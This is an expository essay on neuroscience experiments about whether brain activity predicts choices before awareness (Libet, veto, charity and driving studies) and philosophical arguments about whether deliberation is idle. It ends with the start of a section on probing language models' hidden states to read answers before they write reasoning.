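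Holding back here meant briefly delaying the press. People therefore pressed on every free-choice trial, and the researchers could infer the choice from the response time without relying on reports. The researchers also paid people for fast responses when the cue called for speed. This encouraged people to prepare a fast press on every trial, so that delaying would take some restraint.

A warning appeared 700 ms before each cue, and the EEG drifted negative as people waited. On free-choice trials, the drift was stronger before fast presses than before delayed ones. This difference arose before the cue, when people did not yet know they would have a choice. Trials where the cue told them what to do showed no such difference. Filevich and colleagues concluded that decisions to hold back may depend on unconscious brain activity, and that "free won't may be no more free than free will".

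The statistical evidence is thin. The analysis covered 13 people and three 50 ms windows before the cue. On free-choice trials, the drift differed significantly in only one window, from 100 to 50 ms before the cue (*p* = 0.024, not corrected for testing three windows). This is a difference between averages, and Filevich and colleagues do not report how accurately the drift would predict a single choice.

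Another difficulty is that they counted the slower half of each person's free responses as choices to delay, but a response can also be slow because the person's attention has wandered. They replied that fast and delayed presses differed by around 600 ms, which is more than lapses of attention usually cause, and that wandering attention should have affected the instructed trials too. The first argument is reasonable. The second is weaker, because the cue largely determined whether the instructed presses were fast or slow. A more informative test would be whether the drift predicted speed among presses with the same instruction.

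People might also have decided before the cue what they would do if it gave them a choice, in which case the early activity could reflect a conscious decision. But free responses were about 90 ms slower than instructed ones, which suggests that people were still choosing after the cue, and tests found no departure from randomness in anyone's sequence of choices. Even so, Filevich and colleagues say they can't fully rule out advance decisions.

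### Can a veto have causes?

Libet claimed that people can veto an act after the brain has started to prepare it, and that the veto need not come from an unconscious process. The duel supports the first claim, at least when people get a signal to stop. Filevich and colleagues' result, if it holds up, counts against the second.

Reimer (2022), in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?*, recounts an exchange between Libet and the psychologist Max Velmans about the veto, a person's decision to cancel a movement already under way. Velmans argued that a veto could start unconsciously in the brain and still be the person's own free choice. Libet answered that the person would then only become aware of the choice, not control it. Reimer objects that this answer treats a person as separate from their brain, like a driver who can only brake in a car that steers itself.

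Researchers who study stopping usually describe it as a race between two processes in the brain. One leads towards the movement, the other starts when the stop signal appears, and the movement happens if the stopping process is too slow. A veto of this kind has causes, but it still affects whether the movement happens. In the duel, the red light caused people to stop, and their stopping kept the pedal from going down. Filevich and colleagues' experiment therefore challenges the idea of an uncaused veto, but not the idea that people can stop.

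Whether stopping has to be conscious is less clear. Schleim (2026), in *Free will beyond confusion*, takes the duel as evidence of conscious control because people stopped in response to a light they consciously saw. But they would have seen the light even if an unconscious process had stopped the movement. Schultze-Kraft cites a 2009 experiment in which stimuli that people did not consciously perceive could trigger inhibition of a movement. To find out what awareness contributes, researchers would have to vary whether people notice a stop signal while keeping its other effects on the brain the same.

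The duel also can't show what happens when people change their minds unprompted. Schultze-Kraft chose an outside signal partly because it seems unnatural to ask somebody to decide to move and then quickly decide not to, and partly because earlier brain activity might produce the veto as well as the urge to move. Filevich and colleagues' participants chose for themselves but had little reason to prefer a fast press to a slightly later one. The researchers expect earlier brain activity to have much less influence when people have a strong reason, such as money, to choose one option.

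## Comparing arbitrary choices with choices made for reasons

In most of the experiments so far, such as Libet's wrist movements and Soon and colleagues' button presses, people had no reason to prefer one option over another. *Free Wally* (Verbaarschot, Farquhar and Haselager, 2019) points out that someone who has to explain such a movement can only shrug or say "I just wanted to". An experiment in which people are told not to deliberate can't show directly what deliberation does. Its results apply to deliberate choices only if the brain makes them in much the same way as arbitrary ones.

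According to Maoz and colleagues, researchers chose arbitrary tasks partly because they thought outside factors, such as the value of an option, should not determine a completely free act. But we mostly praise and blame people for things they had reasons to do.

### Choosing between charities

Maoz and colleagues compared the two kinds of choice in 20 people who were active in their communities. The participants rated, from 1 to 7, how much they would like to support each of 50 non-profit organisations with a $1,000 donation. Some of the organisations were on opposite sides of issues such as guns and abortion, so the ratings varied widely.

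Participants then saw two causes at a time and pressed a key with the left or right index finger to pick one. In deliberate blocks, the charity they picked could receive $1,000. In arbitrary blocks, both charities could receive $500 whichever key they pressed, and the team urged them to ignore their preferences. The displays and finger movements were the same in both. A lottery determined which choices led to donations, and the team signed a commitment to pay them with real money. Occasional memory questions gave people a reason to read the causes in arbitrary blocks too.

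The team excluded one person with poor recordings and another who was unusually slow. The remaining 18 clearly weighed their options when the choice mattered:

| Type of choice | Average response time | Picked the higher-rated charity |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate, easy (ratings at least 4 points apart) | 2.13 s | 99% |
| Deliberate, hard (ratings 1 point apart) | 2.52 s | 83% |
| Arbitrary, easy | 0.98 s | 54% |
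| Arbitrary, hard | 1.00 s | 49% |

The team averaged the EEG at the top of the head over the last 500 ms before each press. A clear readiness potential appeared before arbitrary choices. Dividing the published *t* values by √18 gives very large effect sizes of 1.4 standard deviations for easy pairs and 1.2 for hard ones. The corresponding effect sizes for deliberate choices were 0.4 and 0.3, and neither differed significantly from zero. The difference between arbitrary and deliberate choices was significant (*p* = 0.003), with an effect size of about 0.8.

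The slope of the signal over the last second was also nearly seven times steeper before arbitrary choices than before deliberate ones. Individually, 14 of the 18 people had a significant downward slope before arbitrary choices, compared with five before deliberate choices.

The later signal over the side of the brain that controls the moving hand was about the same for both kinds of choice, so people seem to have prepared the finger movement similarly. If the readiness potential were a general sign of preparing to move, it should also have been similar for both.

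### Objections from the reviewers

The journal *eLife* published its reviewers' objections with the replies from Maoz and colleagues. One objection was that deliberate choices took more than twice as long as arbitrary ones, so their readiness potential might have built up too gradually to stand out. At a reviewer's suggestion, the team compared each person's faster deliberate choices, which averaged 1.63 seconds, with their slower arbitrary ones, which averaged 1.40 seconds. The difference in the readiness potential remained (*p* = 0.004).

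A reviewer also worried that the team's filter, which removes very slow drifts from the EEG, had removed a slow readiness potential. With a gentler filter, the difference was still significant among the 14 people who had enough usable data, but less clearly (*p* = 0.039).

The reviewers agreed that the signal was much smaller before deliberate choices but doubted that it was absent, since a small experiment can miss a weak signal. The team had planned for a 99% chance of detecting a readiness potential of about 2.6 microvolts. On the same assumptions, a signal a third of that size would have reached significance only about one time in three. The Bayes factors for a signal before deliberate choices were 0.47 and 0.97, which are inconclusive. With a baseline closer to the movement, the combined Bayes factor fell to 0.332, meaning the data were about three times as probable without a signal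 as with one. One reviewer thought this was still too weak to support any conclusion.

The slopes are better evidence because they don't depend on the baseline. The Bayes factors for the slopes were 0.09 for hard deliberate choices and 0.31 for easy ones. But five of the 18 people had a significant slope, which is more than we would expect by chance, so "much weaker" is a safer description than "absent". Maoz and colleagues reply that a much weaker signal is enough to make generalising from arbitrary choices risky.

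Another objection, harder to dismiss, is that a slow negative wave in the EEG could have added to the apparent readiness potential in the arbitrary condition only. The appearance of the charities set off this wave, which was still developing when people made their arbitrary choices but was over before most deliberate ones. The team answered that the wave peaked 200 to 300 ms after the average arbitrary press, whereas the readiness potential peaked before the press. The reviewer accepted that the wave was not the whole explanation but still thought it contributed. The arbitrary condition also differed somewhat from Libet's task, in which the students had no such display to react to.

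The reviewers were also unconvinced that the results should change anyone's view of free will. Maoz and colleagues did not ask participants when they became aware of their decisions, because clock reports are unreliable and watching a clock can alter the readiness potential. One reviewer pointed out that activity elsewhere in the brain might still precede awareness of a deliberate choice. The team accepts that the experiment is not positive evidence that consciousness plays a larger role in deliberate choices than in arbitrary ones.

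### A model with two processes

To explain the difference, Maoz and colleagues extended Schurger's accumulator model. Their version has two races running in parallel, each between an accumulator for the higher-rated charity and one for the lower-rated charity. One race takes place in an unspecified "Region X" and depends mainly on how much the person values each charity. The other takes place in the SMA, beneath the electrode at the top of the head, and depends mainly on noise.

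When the choice is arbitrary, the press comes when an accumulator in the SMA reaches its threshold. Averaging backwards from that moment produces a ramp, as in the original model. When the choice is deliberate, the race in Region X triggers the press, whatever the level of SMA activity at the time, so the average shows only a slight slope.

The model reproduces the EEG result because the modellers assumed that the SMA has no threshold in deliberate trials. One reviewer of an earlier draft called this assumption too "magic" and asked what would keep the SMA from triggering a movement. Nobody recorded activity in Region X either.

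With the published values, noise also matters less than the team's description suggests. For easy arbitrary choices, the constant push alone would eventually take the two accumulators to 0.45 and 0.40, past the threshold of 0.3. Noise makes the press come sooner. It also largely determines which charity wins, because the two pushes are nearly equal (0.24 and 0.21). For easy deliberate choices, the pushes are 0.23 and 0.06, so the higher-rated charity almost always wins.

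### Other comparisons disagree

The largest comparison found a difference in the opposite direction. Pech, Caspar and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition*, worked with Maoz as a senior author and also reviewed three other experiments:

| Choice that mattered | People | Readiness potential, compared with the less meaningful choice |
|---|---|---|
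| Which charity could receive a donation | 18 | Absent or much weaker |
| How to free a captive whale in a computer game | 41 | No significant difference |
| Moral judgments, supposedly for use in real criminal trials | 29 | No significant difference |
| When to make a 192-metre bungee jump instead of a 1-metre one | 2 | No significant difference |
| Which option would earn more money | 48 | Somewhat stronger |

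Verbaarschot and colleagues designed the whale game, in which friends and hunters approach the whale's cage from both sides of a hill and their identities emerge gradually. Once a day, the player can flush everyone off one side. The game gives people reasons to act or to wait, but different people played the arbitrary version, which makes a small difference in the EEG hard to detect. Pech and colleagues note that the statistical tests in these three experiments could not show that the signals were the same.

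In their own experiment, people squeezed a left or right handgrip to choose between amounts of coloured paint, which filled buckets. The buckets were worth money except in the arbitrary condition. The readiness potential was steeper when money was at stake, but the evidence for this difference was weak, with Bayes factors of 2.1 for easy choices and 3.2 for hard ones.

This experiment avoids one problem with the charity task, because arbitrary and easy deliberate choices took almost the same time (2.32 and 2.37 seconds). But people had to wait at least a second before squeezing, so they could decide early and then prepare the squeeze. They also squeezed harder for money, and earlier research had found larger readiness potentials before more effortful movements. Rewards can also enlarge these potentials, even when the choice is arbitrary. The stronger signal may therefore reflect motivation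 rather than deliberation. Consistent with this, its average size was about the same for easy and hard choices, although people reported deliberating more over the hard ones.

So far, having reasons for a choice seems to affect the readiness potential differently depending on the task. Results from arbitrary choices may not hold for deliberate ones, but there is no good evidence that deliberate choices generally lack the signal.

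### Deciding at the start of the experiment

Participants in Libet's experiment made one choice for reasons when they agreed to take part and follow the instructions. *Conditional-intention* accounts start from that choice. The review *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will* (2019) argues that people form an intention at the start of the experiment that sets up the later decision process. In Libet's task, this intention might be "when I feel the urge, I will flex my wrist". On this view, brain activity before each movement is part of carrying out the intention and reflects a decision still in progress.

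Cheron and Cebolla (2026), in *The performance of mind*, similarly argue that the conscious intention to move came before the readiness potential, and that only awareness of the exact timing came late. Deecke objected to Libet on much the same grounds, and Aflalo and colleagues' recordings from N.S. support his objection.

The account explains why a fluctuation in the motor system leads to a wrist movement in the laboratory but not on the bus home. But the initial intention determines less when people also choose which action to take. Someone who agrees to press one of two buttons has not yet chosen which one, so something later must determine both the button and when to press it. The account gives conscious thought a role at an earlier stage, but it doesn't establish whether the conscious urge just before a movement has any effect.

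A version called COINTOB (conditional intention and integration to bound) extends the idea to deliberate choices. *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (Fong, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) describes its proposed mechanism, in which the same kind of accumulator produces both arbitrary and deliberate choices. The accumulator adds up mostly noise when nothing favours either option, but it also adds up preferences, goals and outside information when the options matter. Maoz and colleagues' model, by contrast, has a separate process for each kind of choice.

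Fong and colleagues tested part of this idea with 49 people, who either chose between two balloon colours for an imaginary party or accepted the only colour on offer. Participants pressed the same key whatever their choice, as soon as they had decided, and then indicated the colour. A signal towards the back of the head, which researchers associate with accumulating evidence, rose more steeply before faster decisions but reached about the same level regardless of speed. An accumulator with a fixed threshold should produce this pattern, which appeared in both free and forced choices.

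The result supports a common mechanism, but it doesn't show that important choices work this way, because little depended on the colour of a balloon. The usual readiness potential at the top of the head was not apparent, even before free choices. This may be because the researchers processed the EEG to sharpen local signals and everyone used the same hand. Its absence in another experiment could therefore have causes other than deliberation.

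### Choosing a turn before knowing which key to press

*Preconscious Prediction of a Driver's Decision Using Intracranial Recordings* (Perez, Mukamel and colleagues, 2015) used a more lifelike task. Six patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain operated a driving simulator from their hospital beds. The car drove itself, but the patients chose whether to turn left or right at each junction. They saw the junction about 12 seconds before reaching it and had to decide on the way. When they arrived, coloured arrows showed whether the keys worked normally or in reverse, so patients could not know earlier which hand they would need. After the turn, they moved a clock's dot back to where it had been when they became aware of deciding.

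The researchers trained decoders on fast brain rhythms (30–100 Hz), using two electrodes at a time. The decoders predicted the turn significantly better than chance in all six patients, beginning 1 to 5.5 seconds (median 4.5) before the reported decision. In each patient's best half-second window, accuracy was between 64% and 82%. Previous turns did not significantly predict the next one, so a habit of switching sides is an unlikely explanation.

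Each of these accuracies is the best of 12 windows, so the typical accuracy was probably lower. If someone guessed at random on 35 trials in each of 12 independent windows, their best score would average about 64%. But Perez and colleagues allowed for the number of windows when they tested for significance, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the predictions.

The separation between turn and hand may not have been complete either. On some trials an obstacle blocked one side of the junction, and patients crashed into it about a quarter of the time. Three-quarters of these crashes happened when the keys were reversed. Patients might have found the reversed keys confusing, but we would also expect this pattern if they had prepared to use the usual hand. Eye movements could also have revealed the direction of the turn, but the researchers did not record them.

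It is also uncertain whether the predictions came before awareness. On average, patients reported deciding 5.95 seconds after the junction appeared, so a prediction 4.5 seconds before the reported decision would come about 1.5 seconds after they first saw the junction. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that patients may have leaned towards one side almost at once and reported the time when they became sure. The clock took 18 seconds to go round, so misplacing the dot by 20 degrees would shift the reported time by one second.

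Even if the predictions did come before awareness, the choices were arbitrary. Patients had no destination, and the researchers told them to choose freely and without an obvious pattern. The experiment therefore suggests that early prediction can extend beyond the choice of a hand, but not that it extends to choices made for reasons. On blocked trials, where patients had a good reason to turn one way, the decoder succeeded in only one patient. But there were far fewer of these trials, so this failure is weak evidence.

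Perez and colleagues point out a problem with repeating the experiment using choices that matter. If one option is worth more to the person, a decoder may detect how much they value it rather than a decision to choose it. In the charity experiment, people's ratings alone would have predicted 99% of their easy deliberate choices before the two charities appeared on the screen.

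## Does prediction show that deliberation does nothing?

In the charity experiment, anyone who had seen a participant's ratings could have predicted nearly all of that person's easy choices. Nobody would conclude from this that the person's preferences made no difference. When a prediction comes from brain activity, however, many people conclude that conscious deliberation did nothing. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

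1. Brain activity predicts a choice before the person is aware of having made it.
2. If so, the brain has already made the choice by then.
3. If the brain makes a choice before the person is aware of it, conscious deliberation had no effect on that choice.
4. What holds for choices in these experiments holds for choices in general.
5. Therefore, conscious deliberation is epiphenomenal. It accompanies our choices but never affects them.

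The experiments support premise 1 for some simple choices, though most of the forecasts were weak. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are much more doubtful.

### The sceptics' case

*Free Will and Neuroscience* (Lavazza, 2016) reports that many scientists initially took the readiness potential as evidence that free will is an illusion. *Is Free Will an Illusion* (Nahmias) collects some of their statements. The neuroscientist Sam Harris wrote in 2012 that "your brain has already determined what you will do". John-Dylan Haynes, a co-author of the 2008 scanner experiment, wondered how he could call a will his own if he didn't know when it occurred or what it had decided.

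The psychologist Daniel Wegner makes a more careful case in *The mind's best trick* (2003). People often think of an action, perform it, and infer that the thought caused it. Wegner points out that they would have the same experience if an unconscious process caused both the thought and the action. He proposes that people feel they have willed an action when a thought comes just before it, matches it, and is its only obvious cause, so they can have this feeling whether or not the thought caused the action.

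Experiments show that the feeling of willing an action can be wrong. In one that Wegner cites, people moved either index finger whenever they heard a click, and they reported willing the movements even though magnetic pulses to the motor cortex influenced which finger they moved. In another, a participant heard words through headphones while moving a cursor around a screen of pictures with a partner secretly working for the experimenters. Shepherd (2015), in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, reports how participants rated the stops on a scale from 0 (allowing the cursor to stop) to 100 (intending to stop it). When the partner forced the cursor to stop on a picture, the average rating was 44 if participants had heard its name 30 seconds earlier and 60 if they had heard it 5 seconds earlier. When the partner let participants stop the cursor themselves, the average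 was 56.

Wegner interprets Libet's results in the same way. The brain produces both the thought and the movement, and the person infers that the thought caused the movement. But he does not accept the conclusion in step 5. Asked whether his evidence means that conscious thought doesn't cause action, a question he raises himself, he answers, "It does not mean this at all." In his view, the feeling of will is only a rough guide to the causes of action, which scientists have to find by experiment. Mele (2018), in *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*, cites other works where Wegner claims that conscious intentions never cause the corresponding actions, but the 2003 argument supports only the weaker view.

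Even on the weaker view, people lose some evidence they rely on. Jill, who chose between two job offers under the scanner cap, might say that she felt her comparison of the offers change her mind. If Wegner is right, that feeling doesn't show that the comparison changed her mind. Shepherd replies that people also have visual illusions, yet their vision is generally accurate. But we know vision is accurate because we can check it in other ways, such as by touching what we see. It is much harder to check whether a thought caused an action.

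### Urges and decisions

Premise 2 assumes that brain activity predicting a choice is the choice itself or comes after it. The philosopher Mele defines deciding as the momentary act of forming an intention in response to uncertainty about what to do. Before deciding whether to eat a biscuit, a person on a diet may feel an urge to take it, picture doing so, and even begin to reach for it. In his chapter of *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience*, edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims (2020), Mele argues that the early readiness potential could reflect an urge, a cause of an urge, preparation, or an imagined movement.

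Mele once took part in a Libet-style experiment. He felt no urges to report, so he silently said "now!" just before each movement and reported when he had said it. His experience shows that W, the reported time, can correspond only loosely to a decision.

He also asks how long a decision takes to produce a movement. In Trevena and Miller's experiments, when people chose to tap, their muscles became active about 150 ms after the tone. If they decided after hearing the tone, the decision took less than 150 ms to reach the muscles, not the roughly 550 ms that Libet's interpretation requires. The comparison is imperfect because people who expect a tone can prepare in advance, but it shows that a decision to move doesn't need half a second to take effect.

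Shepherd describes an experiment in which an expert meditator waited as long as possible after noticing an urge to flex. The readiness potential appeared before the urge as usual, but the meditator could hold off the movement for up to three seconds. This suggests that the signal can precede an urge that the person has not yet decided to act on, though the evidence comes from one unusual person.

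A forecast of someone's choice may reflect only an early bias, as with the 60%-accurate forecasts from brain scans. Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will* suggests that any forecast short of near-perfect accuracy may be ambiguous. Mele writes that even with a much more accurate decoder, we could ask whether it had detected the decision or something that would later cause one.

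### Two causal structures with the same accuracy

A sceptic could drop premise 2 and argue that if brain activity from before someone deliberates already predicts the choice, deliberation does nothing. Whether this follows depends on how the brain activity, the deliberation and the choice are connected.

Suppose that many people each choose between job A and job B. Before they start thinking, a brain scan shows a precursor that favours A in half of them and B in the other half. They then deliberate, come to favour one job, and choose. Two causal structures could lie behind this:

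- In the *chain*, the precursor influences the deliberation, and the deliberation influences the choice. Deliberation comes to favour the same job as the precursor 90% of the time, and people choose the job that their deliberation favours 87.5% of the time.
- In the *fork*, the precursor influences the deliberation and the choice separately. Deliberation again agrees with the precursor 90% of the time, but people choose the precursor's job 80% of the time, whatever their deliberation favours.

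In the chain, the precursor predicts the choice correctly if both steps agree or both disagree:

0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8

Its accuracy is therefore 80% in both structures, so an experimenter who knew only this figure could not tell whether deliberation had any effect. Asking people what they had been thinking would not be enough either. In the fork, deliberation has no effect on the choice, but it still matches the choice 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) because the same precursor influences both, which is Wegner's point about a hidden common cause.

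The structures do come apart when we compare people whose deliberation and precursor favour different jobs:

| Precursor favours | Deliberation favours | Choose A in the chain | Choose A in the fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 87.5% | 80% |
| A | B | 12.5% | 80% |
| B | A | 87.5% | 20% |
| B | B | 12.5% | 20% |

In the chain, the precursor adds no information about the choice once we know what the deliberation favours, whereas in the fork, the deliberation adds none once we know the precursor. Statisticians call taking a variable as known in this way *conditioning* on it.

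Conditioning can mislead if the measurements are imperfect. Suppose the chain is correct, but 10% of the time people misreport which job their deliberation favoured. Among those who report favouring A, about 87% will choose A if the precursor also favours A, but only 50% will if it favours B. The precursor will then seem to influence the choice directly, although it acts only through deliberation. Conversely, if the scan picks up only part of an unconscious cause of both deliberation and choice, deliberation will seem to affect the choice even if it doesn't.

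A better test is to change the deliberation from outside. Suppose the experimenter uses a coin flip to make each person's deliberation favour A or B, and changes nothing else. In the chain, 87.5% choose A when their deliberation favours A, and 12.5% when it favours B. The precursor's accuracy falls to 50%, because the coin has replaced its influence on the deliberation. In the fork, half of the people choose A whichever option their deliberation favours, and the precursor is still right 80% of the time.

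In a real brain, the precursor might influence the choice partly through deliberation and partly by another route. The coin test would then show a smaller but nonzero effect of deliberation.

Nahmias found that people's interpretation of a forecast can depend heavily on how scientists present it. In a pilot study, 152 people read about an imaginary experiment in which a scanner predicted students' course choices with 70% accuracy while the students considered their reasons. In one version, the scientist compared consciousness to a spectator at a play, which amounts to a fork. In the other, he said the experiment showed how conscious deliberation works, as in a chain. Both versions reported the same results, but 63% of those who read the first thought the experiment was evidence against free will, compared with 16% of those who read the second.

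### Intentions formed long before an action

Premise 3 fails if conscious deliberation influenced the action earlier. Mele distinguishes *proximal* intentions, which are about what to do now, from *distal* ones, which are about what to do later. Someone who thinks for an hour on Monday about whether to resign may decide then to tell their manager on Thursday. On Thursday morning, unconscious brain activity may precede their knock on the manager's door, and they may become aware of the urge to knock only at the last moment. But on Monday they had already consciously formed the intention to resign.

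Libet and Wegner concentrated on proximal intentions, which are intentions to act immediately. Their timing evidence could at most show that the final urge came too late to start the movement, not that deliberation days earlier had no effect on what the person did.

A sceptic can reply that the decision on Monday also had unconscious precursors. It may well have, but those precursors could have influenced the decision through an hour of thinking about money and colleagues, or they could have bypassed that thinking. The sceptic needs new evidence about Monday, because brain activity on Thursday can't show which happened.

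### From button presses to choices made for reasons

Libet wrote in 1985 that his findings might apply to "all consciously intended acts", which is essentially premise 4. Mele replies that Libet's participants made arbitrary choices without reasoning about them, so the results may not apply to a decision such as whether to cheat on one's taxes.

Some sceptics now make narrower claims. Kozuch (2020) explains in *Consciousness and Action* that contemporary epiphenomenalists claim only that consciousness does not contribute to certain kinds of action where we would have expected it to. This is easier to defend than the claim that conscious states never have effects, but it does not support a conclusion about all deliberation.

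Others look for evidence in social psychology, where the choices often matter more. Shepherd describes an experiment in which students talked over headphones to someone who seemed to have a seizure and said they might die. Of the students who believed nobody else was listening, 85% got up to help before the recording ended, compared with 62% of those who believed one other person was listening and 31% of those who believed five others were. Shepherd finds such results harder to dismiss than the brain experiments, because people often don't notice how much the situation affects them.

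Even here, an unnoticed influence may work through deliberation. A student who thinks that five others can hear might reason that someone nearer will help. The number of listeners would then affect the decision through that reasoning, even if the student never mentioned the number when explaining what they did. To find out whether the number bypassed the student's reasoning, an experimenter would have to change what the student thought about the other listeners while keeping the number the same.

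### No effect, no conscious effect, or an effect with earlier causes

Arguments about prediction often run together three claims about someone like Jill:

- **Idle deliberation:** she would have taken the same job even if she had weighed the offers differently.
- **Idle awareness:** her weighing of the offers affected her choice, but it would have done so equally well without her being conscious of it.
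- **Determined deliberation:** her weighing of the offers affected her choice, and earlier events determined how she weighed them.

Idle deliberation cannot be true of the same choice as either of the others, since it denies that deliberation had an effect and they both assert it. Idle awareness is compatible with determined deliberation. Different findings bear on each:

| Finding | Idle deliberation | Idle awareness | Determined deliberation |
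|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity precedes a reported urge | Little bearing, as there was little deliberation | Bears only on awareness just before the movement | Doesn't show that the activity determined anything |
| A decoder predicts a choice better than chance | Fits both the chain and the fork | Doesn't separate awareness from other processing | Suggests earlier influences, which need not be decisive |
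| People misjudge which actions they caused | Weakens one common reason for rejecting it | Weakens one common reason for rejecting it | No bearing |
| Choices stay the same when only deliberation changes | Direct support | Counts against it | Counts against it |
| Choices stay the same when only awareness changes | No bearing | Direct support | No bearing |

The view that deliberation does nothing has a more specific version about brain systems, which Nahmias (2002), in *When consciousness matters*, calls *modular epiphenomenalism*. He thinks this is the view Wegner seems to suggest. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Psychology, Volume 4* summarises his definition as the claim that the brain systems involved in conscious decisions do not produce our behaviour, and that other systems, without conscious states, do. Nahmias considers this a real threat to free will, because most people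 and most philosophers think conscious processes must play some part in free actions. But he finds Wegner's evidence for it inconclusive.

Idle awareness is hard to test for a different reason. Mele points out that scientists can't separate a conscious intention from the brain state that underlies it to see what each does alone. In philosophy, *epiphenomenalism* usually means that physical events cause mental events but never the reverse. No experiment can settle whether this is true, so Mele distinguishes it from *scientific epiphenomenalism*, which holds that neither conscious intentions nor the brain states that underlie them help to cause the corresponding movements. An experiment could refute this version by showing that those brain states help to cause the movements.

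The distinction also shows that Wegner uses the word "epiphenomenon" loosely. He compares the feeling of will to a ship's compass, which does not steer but shows the crew where they are heading. As Mele notes, a compass that alerts someone to a danger has had an effect. Similarly, a feeling of having caused something affects a person's behaviour if it leads them to apologise, even if it did not cause the original action.

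### Does it matter if earlier events determined the deliberation?

A sceptic may accept that deliberation affects choices but object that earlier events determined the deliberation. Philosophers usually define determinism as the thesis that a complete description of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, entails what happens at every other time. Nahmias argues that brain experiments can't establish determinism, because the brain is not a closed system and no experiment has shown that a choice had to follow from earlier brain activity.

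*Compatibilists* hold that people could have free will even if determinism were true. They reply that deliberation can be caused by earlier events and still affect the decision. If Jill had cared less about salary, she would have weighed the offers differently and might have taken the other job. This can be true even if earlier events determined how much she cares about salary. Nahmias cites a survey of almost 1,000 philosophers in which 59% identified as compatibilists and 12% thought there is no free will.

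Nahmias's experiments suggest that people who think free will is incompatible with determinism often misunderstand determinism. They take it to mean that beliefs and desires have no effect on what people do, which he calls *bypassing*. In terms of the example, they are told about a chain but imagine a fork. Balaguer also treats determinism and epiphenomenalism as separate threats, and he finds it much less plausible that free will could be compatible with epiphenomenalism than with determinism.

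Schleim objects that compatibilism only moves the problem. If a choice is free because it follows from the person's own preferences, we can still ask how free someone is if their upbringing taught them that certain ethnic groups are inferior. Morris, a philosopher more sympathetic to Wegner, rejects Nahmias's reply to Wegner, which relies on the empirical evidence. He also rejects Daniel Dennett's reply that Libet and Wegner have a mistaken idea of the self.

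The objection about upbringing is serious, but it concerns whether people deserve praise or blame, and it assumes that preferences affect choices. It also doesn't depend on neuroscience. Nahmias observes that people would not be the ultimate source of their actions even if some earlier causes were random.

*Libertarians* about free will, by contrast, think that some choices must be undetermined. Fischborn argues that a brain experiment could in principle prove them wrong by showing that unconscious brain states determine our choices, whether or not the whole universe is deterministic. In Feltz and colleagues' book, the philosopher László Bernáth describes the reply by Nahmias and Adina Roskies, who deny that experiments could show this and that such a finding would rule out libertarian free will. Bernáth thinks that whether an experiment could refute libertarianism depends on the version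 of the theory. Some libertarians believe that only certain decisions are free, and that these don't include a choice between two equivalent buttons.

### What if the forecast were perfect?

Suppose Jill's neuroscientists, who are never wrong, base their forecasts on everything in her brain and everything around her that might affect her. Their success would settle some of the doubts about premise 2, since a slight bias towards one job could not produce a perfect forecast. But it would not show that her deliberation did nothing.

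Suppose every probability in the worked example is 100%. The precursor, the deliberation and the choice then always agree, in both the chain and the fork. A perfect forecast therefore makes the two structures harder to tell apart by observation, because no cases remain where the precursor and the deliberation disagree. Only the coin test still separates them. If the experimenter makes the deliberation favour the other job, everyone in the chain switches jobs and nobody in the fork does.

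To predict Jill's choice, the forecasters may also need to work out how she will deliberate. Her state an hour earlier includes her memories, her feelings about the two cities, and her habits of reasoning. The forecasters must also account for what her friend will say on the phone.

A perfect forecast would matter more to libertarians, since it would be evidence that earlier events determined the choice. Nahmias and Thompson discuss a scanner cap like Jill's in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*. The experiments in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (2014) suggest that most ordinary people don't see perfect prediction from brain activity as a threat to free will unless it makes them worry that someone could manipulate the person. These results are evidence about what people mean by free will, but not about whether deliberation affects their choices.

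Some forecasts would be much more troubling than one based on the whole prior state. Suppose neuroscientists sealed their prediction before Jill read either offer, then decided at random which job would pay more. If the same prediction came true whichever job paid more, her comparison of the salaries could hardly have affected her choice. High accuracy alone would not make the forecast alarming, but it would be alarming if it held even when her reasons changed.

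### Evidence that would show deliberation to be idle

The most direct evidence that deliberation does nothing would be a real version of the coin test in which people chose the same options whatever their deliberation favoured. The experimenters would have to confirm that the deliberation had changed and collect enough choices to rule out a moderate effect. The options would also have to matter to the participants, since deliberation may have little influence on which of two identical buttons people press.

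Giving people a new reason would not be enough to show that deliberation affects their choices. If Jill hears that the second company is about to go bankrupt and takes the first job instead, this shows that the information affected her choice. But Wegner could reply that the news changed the unconscious process that produces both her thoughts and her choices. Similarly, the charity participants' consistent support for causes they had rated highly does not prove that deliberation affected their choices, because their values might have produced the choices directly and the deliberation separately.

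Researchers could better test whether deliberation affects choices by giving everyone the same information and interfering only with how they use it, for example by briefly disrupting the brain processes used to compare options. If people still chose just as well and in the same way, comparing options would appear to have no effect. If their choices became worse or less consistent, that would suggest the comparison matters, provided the disruption had not also affected memory, attention or movement.

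Testing whether awareness affects choices would require a different comparison, in which people process the same information equally thoroughly with and without being conscious of it. If they made the same choices in both cases, awareness would seem to add nothing, at least to choices of that kind. Matching the two conditions would be difficult, because becoming conscious of information may change how the brain processes it. If it does, and the choices change as a result, that would be evidence that consciousness has an effect. On Mele's argument, though, no experiment could separate the effect of awareness itself from the effect of the brain states that underlie it.

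## Reading and changing an AI system's choice before it writes its reasoning

Interventions that are difficult in a brain are easier in a language model with published weights (the trained numbers that determine its output), because researchers can read and overwrite any hidden state. Several teams have used this access to look for answers that are settled before the model writes any reasoning.

### Four kinds of yes-or-no question

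*Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. The models' developers had trained them to follow instructions, but not specifically to reason at length. The models had to say whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a statement fitted a few premises about something such as the order of three books on a shelf.

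Each prompt gave four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The team read the model's hidden state at the final colon. For each task, they built a linear probe from 500 questions and tested it on another 500. They varied whether "yes" was option A or option B, so a preference for one letter could not explain the results.

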